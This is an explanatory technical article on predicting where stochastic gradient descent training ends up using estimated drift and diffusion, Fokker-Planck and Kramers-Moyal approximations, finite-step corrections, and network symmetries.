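# Predicting the outcome of stochastic gradient training from estimated drift and diffusion

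## Stochastic gradient descent as a random process

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants train almost every modern neural network. SGD changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a random handful of training examples. The path of the parameters is therefore random, and two training runs that start at the same point can end at different solutions. Physicists have long had equations for a particle pulled by a steady force and shaken by random kicks, and researchers have applied those equations to training since the late 1980s. They call the average pull drift and the shaking diffusion. If both were known at every point, the Fokker-Planck equation could be used to compute what share of runs will end where. Whether drift and diffusion estimated from recorded runs are good enough for that is a harder and less settled question.

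### Batches, steps and noise

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which form a vector θ. The loss L(θ) is the network's average error over the training set. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

The full gradient needs a pass through all the data, which is expensive. SGD draws a random batch of B examples instead, computes the gradient g of the average error on those examples alone, and moves:

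θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η g(k)

Training time is t = ηk, where k is the number of steps and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error that averages to zero over all possible batches. The covariance of that error at fixed parameters is the gradient noise covariance Σ, a matrix with the noise variance of each parameter on its diagonal. Σ shrinks roughly as 1/B, where B is the batch size, and it also depends on the parameters. At a solution where every example has zero gradient, every batch gradient is zero too, so there is no noise.

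Two copies of a network that start from the same weights can end up in different regions if they are trained with different data orders. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2019) tests for this by measuring the error along the straight line between the two final weight vectors, where a hump means the copies ended up in different regions. According to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision models show no hump if the copies split after an early period of shared training. Before that point, the noise can still send them to different regions. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the same divergence in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Independent runs from one starting point all reached zero training error, but their endpoints fell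 into separate clusters with loss barriers between them.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades quickly as training continues. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a language-model checkpoint by about one part in 100,000, a difference the size of a rounding error, and then trained both versions on the same batches. After 200 steps, the two models' top predictions for the next token differed in 35.7% of cases, while the validation loss had hardly changed. The same change at a later checkpoint had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the two models had settled in different valleys of the loss, and different predictions alone don't establish that.

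### Two valleys

A network with a single parameter x might have a loss curve with two valleys, a narrow one with its bottom at x = −1 and a wide one with its bottom at x = +1, separated by a hill with its top at x = 0. Without noise and with small steps, every run that starts left of the hilltop ends at −1 and every run that starts right of it ends at +1. These two sets of starting points are called basins. Noise changes the outcome mainly for runs that start near the border. It can easily push a run that starts just left of the hilltop over to the other side, but a run deep inside a valley needs an unlikely series of pushes in one direction to get out.

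The second derivative of the loss measures how narrow a valley is. If it is 10 in the narrow valley and 1 in the wide one, moving 0.1 away from the bottom raises the loss by 0.05 in the narrow valley and 0.005 in the wide one. With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. A flat solution has low curvature.

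The valley picture needs some care when applied to real networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that a trained network typically has a few large Hessian eigenvalues and a great many near zero, so the loss around it is steep in a few directions and nearly flat in many others. They also note that in common architectures, rescaling the weights can change the curvature at will without changing the function the network computes, which makes raw sharpness an unreliable way to describe a solution. A curved low-loss path also often connects separate solutions, even where the straight line between them crosses a barrier.

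Basins can still be defined by a procedure. Yang and colleagues stop a run at a checkpoint, remove the noise by computing the gradient on all the data, and see where the run goes. The result depends on the learning rate. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) simulate a one-parameter loss with a sharp and a broad minimum. Noise-free descent settles in the sharp minimum at a small learning rate but jumps out of it into the broad one at a larger rate.

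### The Langevin and Fokker-Planck equations

The Langevin equation describes a single run:

dx = A(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

In a short time dt, the parameter moves by the drift A times dt, plus a random kick. The diffusion D sets the size of the kick. Its randomness comes from dW, a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance dt, independent of everything that came before.

For SGD, the drift A is minus the slope of the loss, and the diffusion D is ηΣ/2. These values come from matching the mean and variance of the parameter's change under SGD and the Langevin equation, which Ohzeki (2026) does in general form in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*. One SGD step lasts a training time η and moves the parameter by −η times the slope on average, with variance η²Σ. Over the same time, the Langevin equation gives a mean change of Aη and a variance of 2Dη. Because the learning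 rate appears only in D, a smaller η weakens the diffusion per unit of training time but leaves the drift unchanged.

Over many runs, let p(x, t) be the density of runs at x at time t. It obeys the Fokker-Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = −∂(A p)/∂x + ∂²(D p)/∂x²

The first term on the right moves density along the drift, so p rises wherever the drift brings in more runs than it takes away. The second term spreads density out. With many parameters, A becomes a vector and D a matrix, and the equation sums the first term over all parameters and the second over all pairs of parameters.

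The equation is in Itô form, so D sits inside both derivatives. This form fits SGD because SGD computes the batch gradient before it moves, so the size of each random kick depends on the run's position before the kick. With D inside both derivatives, if the drift is zero on a bounded interval with no flow through the ends, the density p settles so that D·p is constant, and runs concentrate where the noise is weak.

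*Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) proves that, for sufficiently smooth losses and a fixed training time, the average over runs of any reasonable function of the parameters differs between SGD and the Langevin equation by at most a constant times the learning rate η. The equation does not trace any particular run, because its random numbers are unrelated to the batches that the run draws.

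### A quadratic loss, solved

Near the bottom of a valley most smooth losses look like a parabola, L = ½hx², with curvature h. Let the noise variance Σ be constant. Then A = −hx, D = ηΣ/2, and the Langevin equation becomes

dx = −hx dt + √(ηΣ) dW

Physicists call this the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. The effects of the starting point x₀ and of each kick fade exponentially. The position at any time t is a non-random term plus a sum of independent Gaussian kicks, so its density is Gaussian and we only need to find its mean m and variance v.

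The Fokker-Planck equation supplies both. Multiply it by x and integrate over all x. The diffusion term drops out, which leaves dm/dt = −hm. Multiply by (x − m)² instead, integrate by parts, and the result is dv/dt = −2hv + ηΣ. With all runs starting at x₀, the solutions are

m(t) = x₀ e^(−ht)

v(t) = (ηΣ/2h) (1 − e^(−2ht))

The mean moves to the minimum of the loss. The variance grows until the pull toward the minimum balances the gradient noise, at ηΣ/2h, and the density then stops changing. This stationary density is proportional to exp(−L/D), as it is for a physical particle at temperature D. Ohzeki gets the same form for a loss of any shape, provided the noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions, which is not true of real gradient noise.

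With η = 0.1 and Σ = 1, the Langevin approximation gives a typical distance from the bottom of 0.22 for the wide valley from before (h = 1) and 0.07 for the narrow one (h = 10). The second figure is too small because the step is no longer short at ηh = 1. A formula in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a true variance there of twice the Langevin value.

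The predictions closely match training when the step size is small. Li and colleagues used two training examples whose average loss is x², starting at x = 1 with η = 0.005. Over 5,000 runs, the mean and standard deviation of x followed the predicted curves. Their formula predicts that fluctuation overtakes descent at about step 264.

A parabola has only one valley, so the analysis above can't predict which valley a run ends in. With two valleys and weak noise, the same equation gives a probability density with two peaks, each close to the Gaussian above. The area under each peak is the share of runs in that valley. Local curvature and noise determine a peak's shape, but its area depends on the whole path that runs take during training.

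### Where the idea came from

Leen and Moody, in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1992), trace the approach to Ritter and Schulten, who derived a Fokker-Planck equation for a self-organising map in 1988, and to Radons and colleagues, who did so for backpropagation in 1990. Leen and Moody treated general learning rules, using the average update as the drift and the average product of updates as the diffusion. They showed that the stationary density is generally not thermal. In a simple linear filter, for example, the noise grows with distance from the optimum, which gives the density heavier tails than a Gaussian.

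In the second part of *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, Orr and Leen point out that the convergence theorems of the time did not predict which of several optima a run would reach. They tested a network with nine weights that learns the exclusive-or function, confined to a line through weight space with a global optimum and two local ones. They solved the Fokker-Planck equation on that line and simulated 10,000 networks. In both, the density left the local optima and gathered at the global one. The predicted time to get there also matched the simulations at a learning rate of 0.025. The match was worse at larger rates and poor on a second, steeper line.

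Li, Tai and E proved a theorem justifying the approximation in 2015 and used the approximation to tune learning rates. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, use the stationary density to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, which is usually slow to sample from. They choose the learning rate and batch size that bring the Gaussian in which SGD hovers as close as possible to the posterior, then run SGD to draw approximate samples. The argument assumes Gaussian noise with constant covariance, small steps and a quadratic loss. They note that the early search phase often violates these assumptions.

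The best understood part of the theory covers training after a run has settled into one valley of the loss. This is a problem for predicting endpoints, because runs settle into a valley early in training. In most of the settings that Yang and colleagues tried, runs had stopped changing valleys by the time they classified every training image correctly.

### Three claims

Forecasting an endpoint from estimated drift and diffusion requires three assumptions, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

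The first is that the equation describes training. If it does, solving it with the true drift and diffusion should give a density that matches the spread of real runs. The theorem of Li and colleagues supports this for small learning rates. Orr and Leen's better cases also support it, but their steep line is evidence against it.

The second is that the coefficients can be estimated from recorded runs. Orr and Leen did not need this, because their training set had four patterns and they could compute the coefficients at any point by averaging over all of them. The smaller language model of Liu and colleagues has 76.8 million parameters, and its diffusion matrix would have about 3 × 10¹⁵ distinct entries at every point in parameter space. Drift and diffusion therefore have to be measured for a few summary variables instead. They make sense only if those variables have the Markov property, meaning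 that their present values alone determine the probabilities of their future values. Even the full set of weights can lack this property. Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, and two checkpoints with the same weights but different averages take different next steps.

The third claim is that the estimated equation predicts where new runs end, when those runs were not used to estimate it. This does not follow from the other two claims. Runs tend to leave a hilltop quickly, so there may be little data in the one place where a small error in the drift changes how the probability density divides between the two sides. Conversely, with only two possible endings, a crude equation may correctly predict the share of runs that reach each one but get their paths wrong.

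What counts as success also depends on whether the forecast is for many runs or for one. The Fokker-Planck equation gives the share of runs that should end in each valley. If it gives the wide valley 70%, then about 70 of 100 fresh runs should end there, give or take five, and a count of 50 would refute the forecast. For a single run the best guess is the wide valley, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time even if the equation is perfect. Better estimates of drift and diffusion would not help, because the outcome depends on batches that have not yet been drawn. Waiting does help, because the commitment probability, which is the chance of reaching one solution before the other given the run's present state, moves towards 0 or 1 as the run comes down from the hill. A forecast for one run is therefore useful only if that probability gets close to 0 or 1 while a good part of the training remains.

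## The drift and diffusion implied by the update rule

Matching the mean and variance of one SGD step gives a drift of −∇L and a diffusion of ηΣ/2. A longer derivation shows what this match leaves out. It starts from an exact equation for how one step changes the density of runs, expands it in powers of the learning rate, and drops terms to get the Fokker-Planck equation. The dropped terms hardly matter at small learning rates. At larger ones, the Fokker-Planck equation can predict half the true spread of runs around a solution, or a steady spread when the true spread grows without limit.

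### One step, exactly

Take a network with a single parameter x, and many runs whose density after k steps is p(x, k). A run at y moves to y − ηg(y), where the gradient g(y) depends on the batch that the run happens to draw. The density after the next step adds up the runs that arrive at x from everywhere:

p(x, k+1) = ∫ W(x | y) p(y, k) dy

Here W(x | y) is the probability density of a step from y to x. Physicists call this kind of equation a master equation.

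Li and colleagues tested their theory on a problem with two examples, whose losses (x − 1)² − 1 and (x + 1)² − 1 average to x². With a batch size of one, a step moves a run from y to either (1 − 2η)y + 2η or (1 − 2η)y − 2η, each with probability one half. At η = 0.005, every step shrinks the position by 1% and then adds or subtracts 0.01. The distribution of the position looks Gaussian only after many steps, when many of these small random changes have added up.

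The master equation is exact if SGD draws every batch afresh from the whole training set. Most training code instead shuffles the data and works through it before reshuffling, so each batch depends on the ones before it. At fixed parameters, the batches' gradient errors sum to zero over each pass. Ignashin and colleagues compared the two methods on a 386-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits, starting all runs from the same point. Shuffling left the average path almost unchanged but strongly reduced the spread between runs. A diffusion of ηΣ/2 can therefore overstate the randomness of ordinary training. The error should be largest in flat directions, where the displacements caused by batch noise last long enough to cancel over a whole pass.

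### The Kramers-Moyal expansion

To turn the master equation into something like the Fokker-Planck equation, take any smooth function φ of the parameter. One step changes its value from φ(x) to φ(x − ηg), and a Taylor series gives

φ(x − ηg) = φ(x) − ηg φ′(x) + ½η²g² φ″(x) − …

Average both sides over batches and over runs, then integrate by parts until every derivative acts on the density instead of on φ. The result holds whatever φ is, so the densities themselves must satisfy

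p(x, k+1) − p(x, k) = η ∂(⟨g⟩p)/∂x + (η²/2) ∂²(⟨g²⟩p)/∂x² + (η³/6) ∂³(⟨g³⟩p)/∂x³ + …

where ⟨ ⟩ stands for the average over batches at fixed x. This is the Kramers-Moyal expansion, which *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning* (2026) derives by the same route for random processes in general. The nth Kramers-Moyal coefficient is the average nth power of the change over a short time, divided by that time. An SGD step changes x by −ηg and lasts a time η. The first coefficient is therefore −⟨g⟩, which is −L′, and the second is η⟨g²⟩. Since the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, η⟨g²⟩ = η(Σ + L′²).

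Three simplifications lead to the Fokker-Planck equation. We divide by η and replace the change over one step with a time derivative, drop the third and all higher terms, and drop L′² from the second coefficient. The resulting equation has the same drift, −L′, and the same diffusion, ηΣ/2, that matching gives. The same steps work for many parameters. Ohzeki describes the approximation as a limit of small learning rate and many steps.

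Dropping the squared slope L′² is harmless for a physical particle such as a pollen grain, which can be observed over ever shorter times τ. As τ shrinks, the variance of the grain's random kicks shrinks like τ and the square of its steady movement shrinks like τ², so the steady part becomes negligible. An SGD step can't be subdivided in this way because it always lasts η, and the noise and the squared slope both contribute to its mean square at order η². Ignashin and colleagues object to the Langevin equation mainly because it keeps the noise term and discards the squared slope.

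Cutting the series after two terms is easier to defend. By Pawula's theorem, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out, a Kramers-Moyal expansion either stops after its second term or has infinitely many terms. For SGD it has infinitely many, because a run moves in discrete jumps. Keeping a third or fourth term is not an obvious improvement, since the truncated equation can then give negative probabilities. If the loss is a parabola, the higher terms don't affect the mean or variance. The equation for the variance comes from multiplying by x² and integrating by parts, which removes the higher terms because the third derivative of x² is zero.

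### Coefficients without trajectories

Both coefficients depend only on the training data, the hyperparameters and the current weights, so computing them requires no recorded runs. One pass over the data at a checkpoint gives the gradient of every example. The average of these gradients determines the drift, and their covariance divided by B is Σ if SGD draws examples independently. Σ is too large to store, but the noise along one direction is easy to compute from the variance of the gradients' projections onto that direction. Ignashin and colleagues did this for 20 directions in a language model with 6.6 million parameters, using 500 batches at a single checkpoint.

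Such a calculation is of little use for forecasting in the full parameter space. Simulating the Langevin equation requires the full gradient at every step, so it takes far more compute than the SGD run it approximates. Training more copies of the network takes less compute and involves no approximation.

Recorded runs become useful when a few summary variables replace the full set of weights. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 10y²) and only the loss is recorded. A run at (1, 0) and a run at (0, 0.32) both have a loss of about 0.5. Without noise, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, which is about 1 at (1, 0) and about 10 at (0, 0.32). The drift of the loss at 0.5 is therefore an average over all the runs with this loss, and it depends on how many of them are at each place. The update rule doesn't determine how many are at each place. This depends on where the runs started and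 what has happened to them since, so it can only be learned from the runs.

### What finite steps do to the spread

Ignashin and colleagues show the cost of the missing squared slope in a toy model. The gradient on each batch is G + Hx, where G has mean zero and variance d, and the curvature H varies from batch to batch with mean λ and variance Γ. The average loss is a parabola with its bottom at zero. One step sends x to (1 − ηH)x − ηG. Squaring this and averaging, with G and H independent, gives the variance v of the position after each step, once the mean has settled at zero:

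v(k+1) = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ] v(k) + η²d

If the bracket is below 1, the variance settles at

ηd / (λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ)

The Langevin equation uses the noise variance at x, which is d + Γx², and so its variance obeys dv/dt = −2λv + η(d + Γv). This settles at

ηd / (2λ − ηΓ)

The two denominators differ only by ηλ², which comes from the squared slope. With η = 0.5, λ = 1 and d = 1, the long-run variances are as follows.

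| Variance Γ of the batch curvature | SGD | Langevin equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3.2 | grows without limit | 1.25 |

In the last row the bracket equals 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05, so the variance grows by 5% at every step, whereas the Langevin equation gives a stable spread of runs.

The variance can grow without most runs diverging. If H is Gaussian in the last row, the average logarithm of |1 − ηH| is about −0.6, so a typical run's distance from the bottom shrinks to about 55% of its value at each step, before fresh noise is added. The variance grows because a few runs draw several extreme curvatures in a row. Schmid and Murray make the same distinction for neural networks, where the variance can diverge at a curvature that leaves typical runs bounded. Forecasting endpoints requires estimating the share of runs that leave a valley, and the variance alone is a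 poor guide to that share.

Ignashin and colleagues propose restoring the missing term by using a diffusion of η(Σ + L′²)/2. This gives the right long-run variance in the toy model and the right condition for that variance to exist. It is less suited to describing how training approaches a solution. If every batch contains all the data, Σ is zero and all runs from one starting point follow the same path, but the modified equation still adds noise whenever the slope is not zero.

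Li and colleagues instead correct the drift by replacing the loss L with L + (η/4)|∇L|², and they prove that the error of the resulting second-order equation shrinks like η² rather than η. On their two-example problem with η = 0.1, a start at x = 1 and ten steps, the mean position is 0.107 under SGD, 0.135 under the ordinary Langevin equation and 0.111 under the corrected one. The corrected equation is worse for the long-run variance, giving 0.091 when the true value is 0.111 and the ordinary equation gives 0.100. The theorem allows an error of order η² in the variance, which is itself only of order η, so a higher-order equation need not be better at predicting how far runs spread.

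The spread matters most at a hilltop, where it determines which way runs fall. Suppose the hilltop is an upside-down parabola with curvature −c and constant noise Σ. Each step multiplies the distance from the top by 1 + ηc, so noise from early steps grows the most. The side on which a run ends depends on its starting point plus a weighted sum of the noise from all its steps. The variance of that sum is ηΣ/(2c + ηc²) for SGD and ηΣ/(2c) for the Langevin equation. The Langevin variance is 5% too large at ηc = 0.1 and only 50% too large at ηc = 1. In a valley, the corresponding ratio can grow without bound as the curvature increases. The Langevin equation may therefore still predict fairly well how runs divide between the two sides of a hill, even if it describes runs in a sharp valley poorly.

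### Sharp and flat directions

In a real network, Ignashin and colleagues look at the directions given by the eigenvectors of the average Hessian at a solution. To a good approximation, the spread in each direction evolves independently. If all runs start at the solution, the toy recursion gives the variance in a direction with curvature λ after n steps:

v(n) = ηd (1 − qⁿ) / (2λ − η(λ² + Γ)), with q = (1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ

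When ηλ is small, the variance levels off after a few multiples of 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, 1/(2ηλ) is 10 steps if the curvature λ is 50, and 50,000 steps if it is 0.01. Before levelling off, the variance grows linearly, as η²dn. Ignashin and colleagues call the sharp directions confined and the nearly flat ones diffusive. Most directions in a trained network are nearly flat, so a large part of the distribution does not become stationary within a training run, and formulas that assume a stationary density do not apply to that part.

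They also find that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, d ≈ γλ, with the same γ for all sharp directions. One reason could be that an example's loss depends on the weights mainly through one weighted sum of them. That example's gradient and curvature then both come from the coefficients in that sum, so directions with a large gradient also have high curvature. The curvature cancels from the long-run variance, which is about ηγ/2 in every sharp direction. By contrast, a physical particle at a fixed temperature spreads more in flat directions than in sharp ones. SGD runs spread little in each flat direction because the noise there is weak, but there are so many flat directions that together they still separate the runs noticeably.

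Experiments on small networks support this. In the 386-parameter network, whose largest curvature was about 6, the spread of 1,000 runs from one point levelled off in sharp directions and kept growing in flat ones. The same happened in a 960-parameter transformer trained on a simple text task, whose largest curvature was about 217. The theory does not determine γ, so these tests compare the pattern of spread across directions, not its absolute size.

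Ignashin and colleagues ran a more quantitative test on the language model with 6.6 million parameters. They trained it until the loss stopped improving, took 100 further steps with the full gradient, and started 50 runs from that point at each of three learning rates. They measured the variance along the 20 sharpest directions, fitting γ at η = 0.001 and using the same value at 0.005 and 0.010. The discrete formula was typically within 10% of the measured variance. The Langevin value was within 3% of the discrete formula at η = 0.001 but about 23% below the measured variance at η = 0.010. The formulas imply roughly this gap at η = 0.010. The curvatures lie between 46.5 and 55.8, so ηλ is about 0.5, and leaving out the ηλ² term lowers the variance by about a quarter.

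The agreement is a very weak test of whether the spread is independent of curvature, because the 20 curvatures are so close together. Nothing at this scale tested the flat directions, which are nearly all of them. Measuring the gradient noise directly at the checkpoint gave a γ of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.81 × 10⁻⁴ from the spread of the runs, so a forecast made from the checkpoint alone would have been about a fifth too low. Ignashin and colleagues regard the two values as consistent, given the uncertainty of the estimates.

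### When a step overshoots the minimum

On a parabola with curvature λ and constant noise, SGD multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ at each step and adds a random amount. A diffusion with drift −κx, observed at intervals of η, multiplies the distance by e^(−κη) between observations and also adds a random amount. Since e^(−κη) always lies between 0 and 1, the two can match only if 1 − ηλ is positive, so ηλ must be below 1. Chan and Tong (1987) showed in *A Note on Embedding a Discrete Parameter ARMA Model* that a linear recursion with Gaussian noise does not always have a continuous-time counterpart of the same kind.

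If ηλ is below 1, the exact match has the rate κ = −log(1 − ηλ)/η, the formula that *Red noise in continuous-time stochastic modelling* (2022) uses to convert such recursions. The drift and diffusion then differ from the standard −L′ and ηΣ/2. At ηλ = 0.5, the matching drift is 1.39 times as strong as −L′, and the matching diffusion is 0.92ηΣ, nearly twice the standard value. Both corrections vanish as ηλ approaches 0.

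If ηλ lies between 1 and 2, each SGD step overshoots the minimum, so apart from the noise the iterates alternate in sign while they shrink. Successive iterates have a correlation of 1 − ηλ, which is negative. A stationary one-dimensional diffusion with fixed coefficients cannot have a negative correlation between its values at two times, even if its drift is nonlinear. Given its value halfway between the two times, the earlier and later values are independent, and they have the same expected value because the process is statistically the same forwards and backwards. Their covariance is therefore the variance of that shared expected value, which cannot be negative.

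Adding a finite number of correction terms to the drift does not reproduce the divergence of gradient descent on a parabola when ηλ exceeds 2. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied full-batch gradient descent and showed that truncating the usual series of corrections at any order gives an equation that always converges to the bottom of the parabola. The exact rate, log(1 − ηλ)/η, becomes a complex number when ηλ is above 1, and the paper uses it to build an equation whose solution turns half a circle in the complex plane at each step. The real part of the solution therefore alternates in sign, as gradient descent does. On a small network, this equation followed gradient descent better than the alternatives over short stretches, but it accumulated errors over longer ones where ηλ was above 2.

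A simpler option is to record only every second iterate. The factor over two steps, (1 − ηλ)², is positive, so the recorded iterates don't show the back-and-forth movement. *Edge Flow* (2026) does something similar for full-batch training near the stability limit. It follows the midpoint between two alternating positions and treats the size of the oscillation as a separate variable.

### Equations for the mean and the spread

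Schmid and Murray's equation keeps a term that the standard derivation drops when it replaces a step with a time derivative. The change in the density p over one step, divided by η, is ∂p/∂t + (η/2)∂²p/∂t² plus smaller terms. T denotes the operator ∂/∂t + (η/2)∂²/∂t². Keeping the second-derivative term cancels the part of the squared gradient that all runs share and leaves the part that differs between them. Full-batch runs from one starting point therefore stay together, as they should.

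Schmid and Murray do not solve for the whole density. They assume that it is close to Gaussian and follow its mean m and its variance v. With one parameter, their equations are

T m = −L′(m) − ½v L‴(m)

T v = −2λv + η(λ² + Γ)v + ηΣ + (a term that couples the gradient noise to the third derivative)

where λ = L″(m) is the curvature at the mean and Γ is again its variance over batches. With many parameters, m becomes a vector, v the covariance matrix C of the runs, and λ the Hessian.

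The second term in the equation for the mean is the effect of the spread. Runs on either side of the mean are on different slopes, and if the loss is steeper on one side, the average of those slopes differs from the slope at the mean. The mean therefore descends the effective loss L + ½vλ, with v held fixed. This pushes it towards lower curvature, more strongly when the runs are more spread out. On a parabola the third derivatives are zero, and the variance settles at the same value as in Ignashin and colleagues' toy model.

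The variance equation also gives the stability threshold. With full batches it reduces to T v = λ(ηλ − 2)v, so the variance shrinks if λ is below 2/η and grows if λ is above it. The update itself gives the same threshold, since |1 − ηλ| is below 1 only when ηλ is below 2. The ordinary Langevin equation has no such threshold on a parabola with constant noise, because its variance there is finite at any curvature.

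Batch noise lowers the threshold. A step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηh)², where h is the curvature on the current batch, and the average of this square is larger than the square of the average. If κ now denotes the variance of the curvature across examples divided by λ², the threshold is about

2 / (η(1 + κ/B))

With κ = 5 and B = 10, the threshold drops from 2/η to 1.33/η. Schmid and Murray checked the formula on a 545-parameter network by nudging pairs of copies apart along the sharpest direction and measuring how one SGD step changed the gap. The formula captured the drop in the threshold as the batches got smaller. The coupling to the third derivative changed the result by less than 1%.

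Schmid and Murray's larger tests compare their equations with many trained copies of small networks. One network has two linear layers of two units each, with eight weights in total. Although the network is linear, its loss has saddle points, and training passes close to two of them. Schmid and Murray trained 800 copies from the same starting point with different batches. At large learning rates and small batches, their equations followed the average loss much more closely than noise-free gradient flow did. The predicted variance rose and fell at the right times as the network passed each saddle, but its peaks were too high. The excess grew as the batches became smaller and the distribution of the runs became more lopsided.

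The other network has 4,753 parameters and distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Schmid and Murray trained it partway, then started 256 copies from the same weights and followed them for 200 steps. The predicted mean matched the measured mean to within the sampling error from 256 copies. Ignoring the spread increased the error in the mean by 4% to 13% in the median case, depending on the batch size, so correcting for it helps a little. At low and moderate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value, over a range in which the variance changed a hundredfold. The total variance is a sum over all directions, so errors in individual directions could cancel.

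The agreement broke down at small batch sizes, where the distribution was no longer close to Gaussian. Schmid and Murray found that the error in the variance grew as the tail of the loss across copies got heavier. With batches of 32, where the tail was heaviest, some sets of copies diverged.

These tests cover stretches of training in which the runs stay together, but a forecast of endpoints needs the stretches in which they separate, where the equations do worst. In Schmid and Murray's one-parameter example, the curvature of the sharp valley exceeds 2/η at the larger learning rate, η = 0.1, and the variance in the equations blew up as the runs left the valley. Schmid and Murray halted the calculation at step 4 and restarted it at step 7 with the mean and variance of the simulated runs. The equations explain why the runs left, but Schmid and Murray had to use a simulation to find where they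 went.

A mean and a variance also cannot describe runs that settle in different valleys. If half of the runs end at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A Gaussian with these values peaks at 0, on the hilltop between the valleys, where there are no runs. Schmid and Murray acknowledge this and suggest using a Fokker-Planck equation for the few directions in which the distribution splits, and the mean and variance for all the others. They have not yet built this hybrid. The method is also hard to scale because the covariance matrix has as many rows as the network has parameters, and their largest network has fewer than 5,000.

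## Choosing the outcome to predict and the variables to record

Using a Fokker-Planck equation in a few variables, as Schmid and Murray suggest, requires first deciding which final states count as different solutions and which variables to record during training. Symmetries of the network complicate both choices.

### When two runs count as the same solution

The distance between the two final weight vectors is a poor measure of how much the trained networks differ, because many different weight vectors give networks that compute the same function. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, changes the weight vector but not the network's output. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. With an activation such as ReLU, which keeps positive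 sums and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

If the starting weights are relabelled and the batches stay the same, SGD produces the same run with the weights relabelled throughout. Rescaling the weights, however, changes how the network trains. Take a network with two weights and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the sharpness at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. With η = 0.1 the stability threshold 2/η is 20, so noise-free descent can settle at the first but not at the second. If only the output matters, the outcome label can ignore rescaling, but the recorded variables must still distinguish rescaled copies because they train differently.

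The loss barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between two networks, minus the average loss at its ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θₐ + λθ_b) − ½[L(θₐ) + L(θ_b)]

Symmetries can create a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight example, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, but halfway between them the product of the weights is 25.5 and the loss is about 300. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier can be arbitrarily large in networks with a homogeneous activation, such as leaky ReLU, between the last two layers. Under further assumptions, it can be arbitrarily large even after permuting the neurons of the first two layers.

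The usual remedy for relabelling is to match the neurons first. Weight matching looks for the permutation that brings one network's weights closest to the other's, and how well it works depends on network width. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At the standard width and at twice that width, the barriers stayed large even after matching. Earlier work had needed networks 16 to 32 times as wide as usual to remove them. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening alone steadily improves merged networks until they perform as well as the originals, without any permutation. A barrier label may therefore depend more on the width than on the runs. There is little to forecast when independent runs always reach different solutions, as in a narrow network, or always reach the same one, as in a wide enough network.

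Runs that share an early stretch of training are easier to compare. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they are the other usual case in which the loss stays low along the straight line between two runs' weights. The shared early training already gives the neurons a common order, so a loss barrier between two such runs is less likely to come only from the neurons being ordered differently.

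Two networks with a low barrier between them can still compute different functions. Kiss and colleagues moved a network of 16 times the usual width a tenth of the way towards its matched partner, and test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it in a random direction had no such effect. The gain is small, but it would be hard to explain if the two networks computed the same function.

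Comparing outputs avoids the symmetries. One way is to count the test examples that both networks misclassify. Two networks that each get 500 of 10,000 images wrong would share about 25 errors if the errors were unrelated, and 500 if they were identical. But some images are hard for every network, so the overlap can be high between runs that have little else in common. The overlap also varies by degree, while a forecast needs a few separate classes. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) found that networks with very different architectures, optimisers and starting weights follow the same low-dimensional surface in the space of predictions. Predictions are therefore good for measuring how far training has got, but perhaps poor for distinguishing its outcomes.

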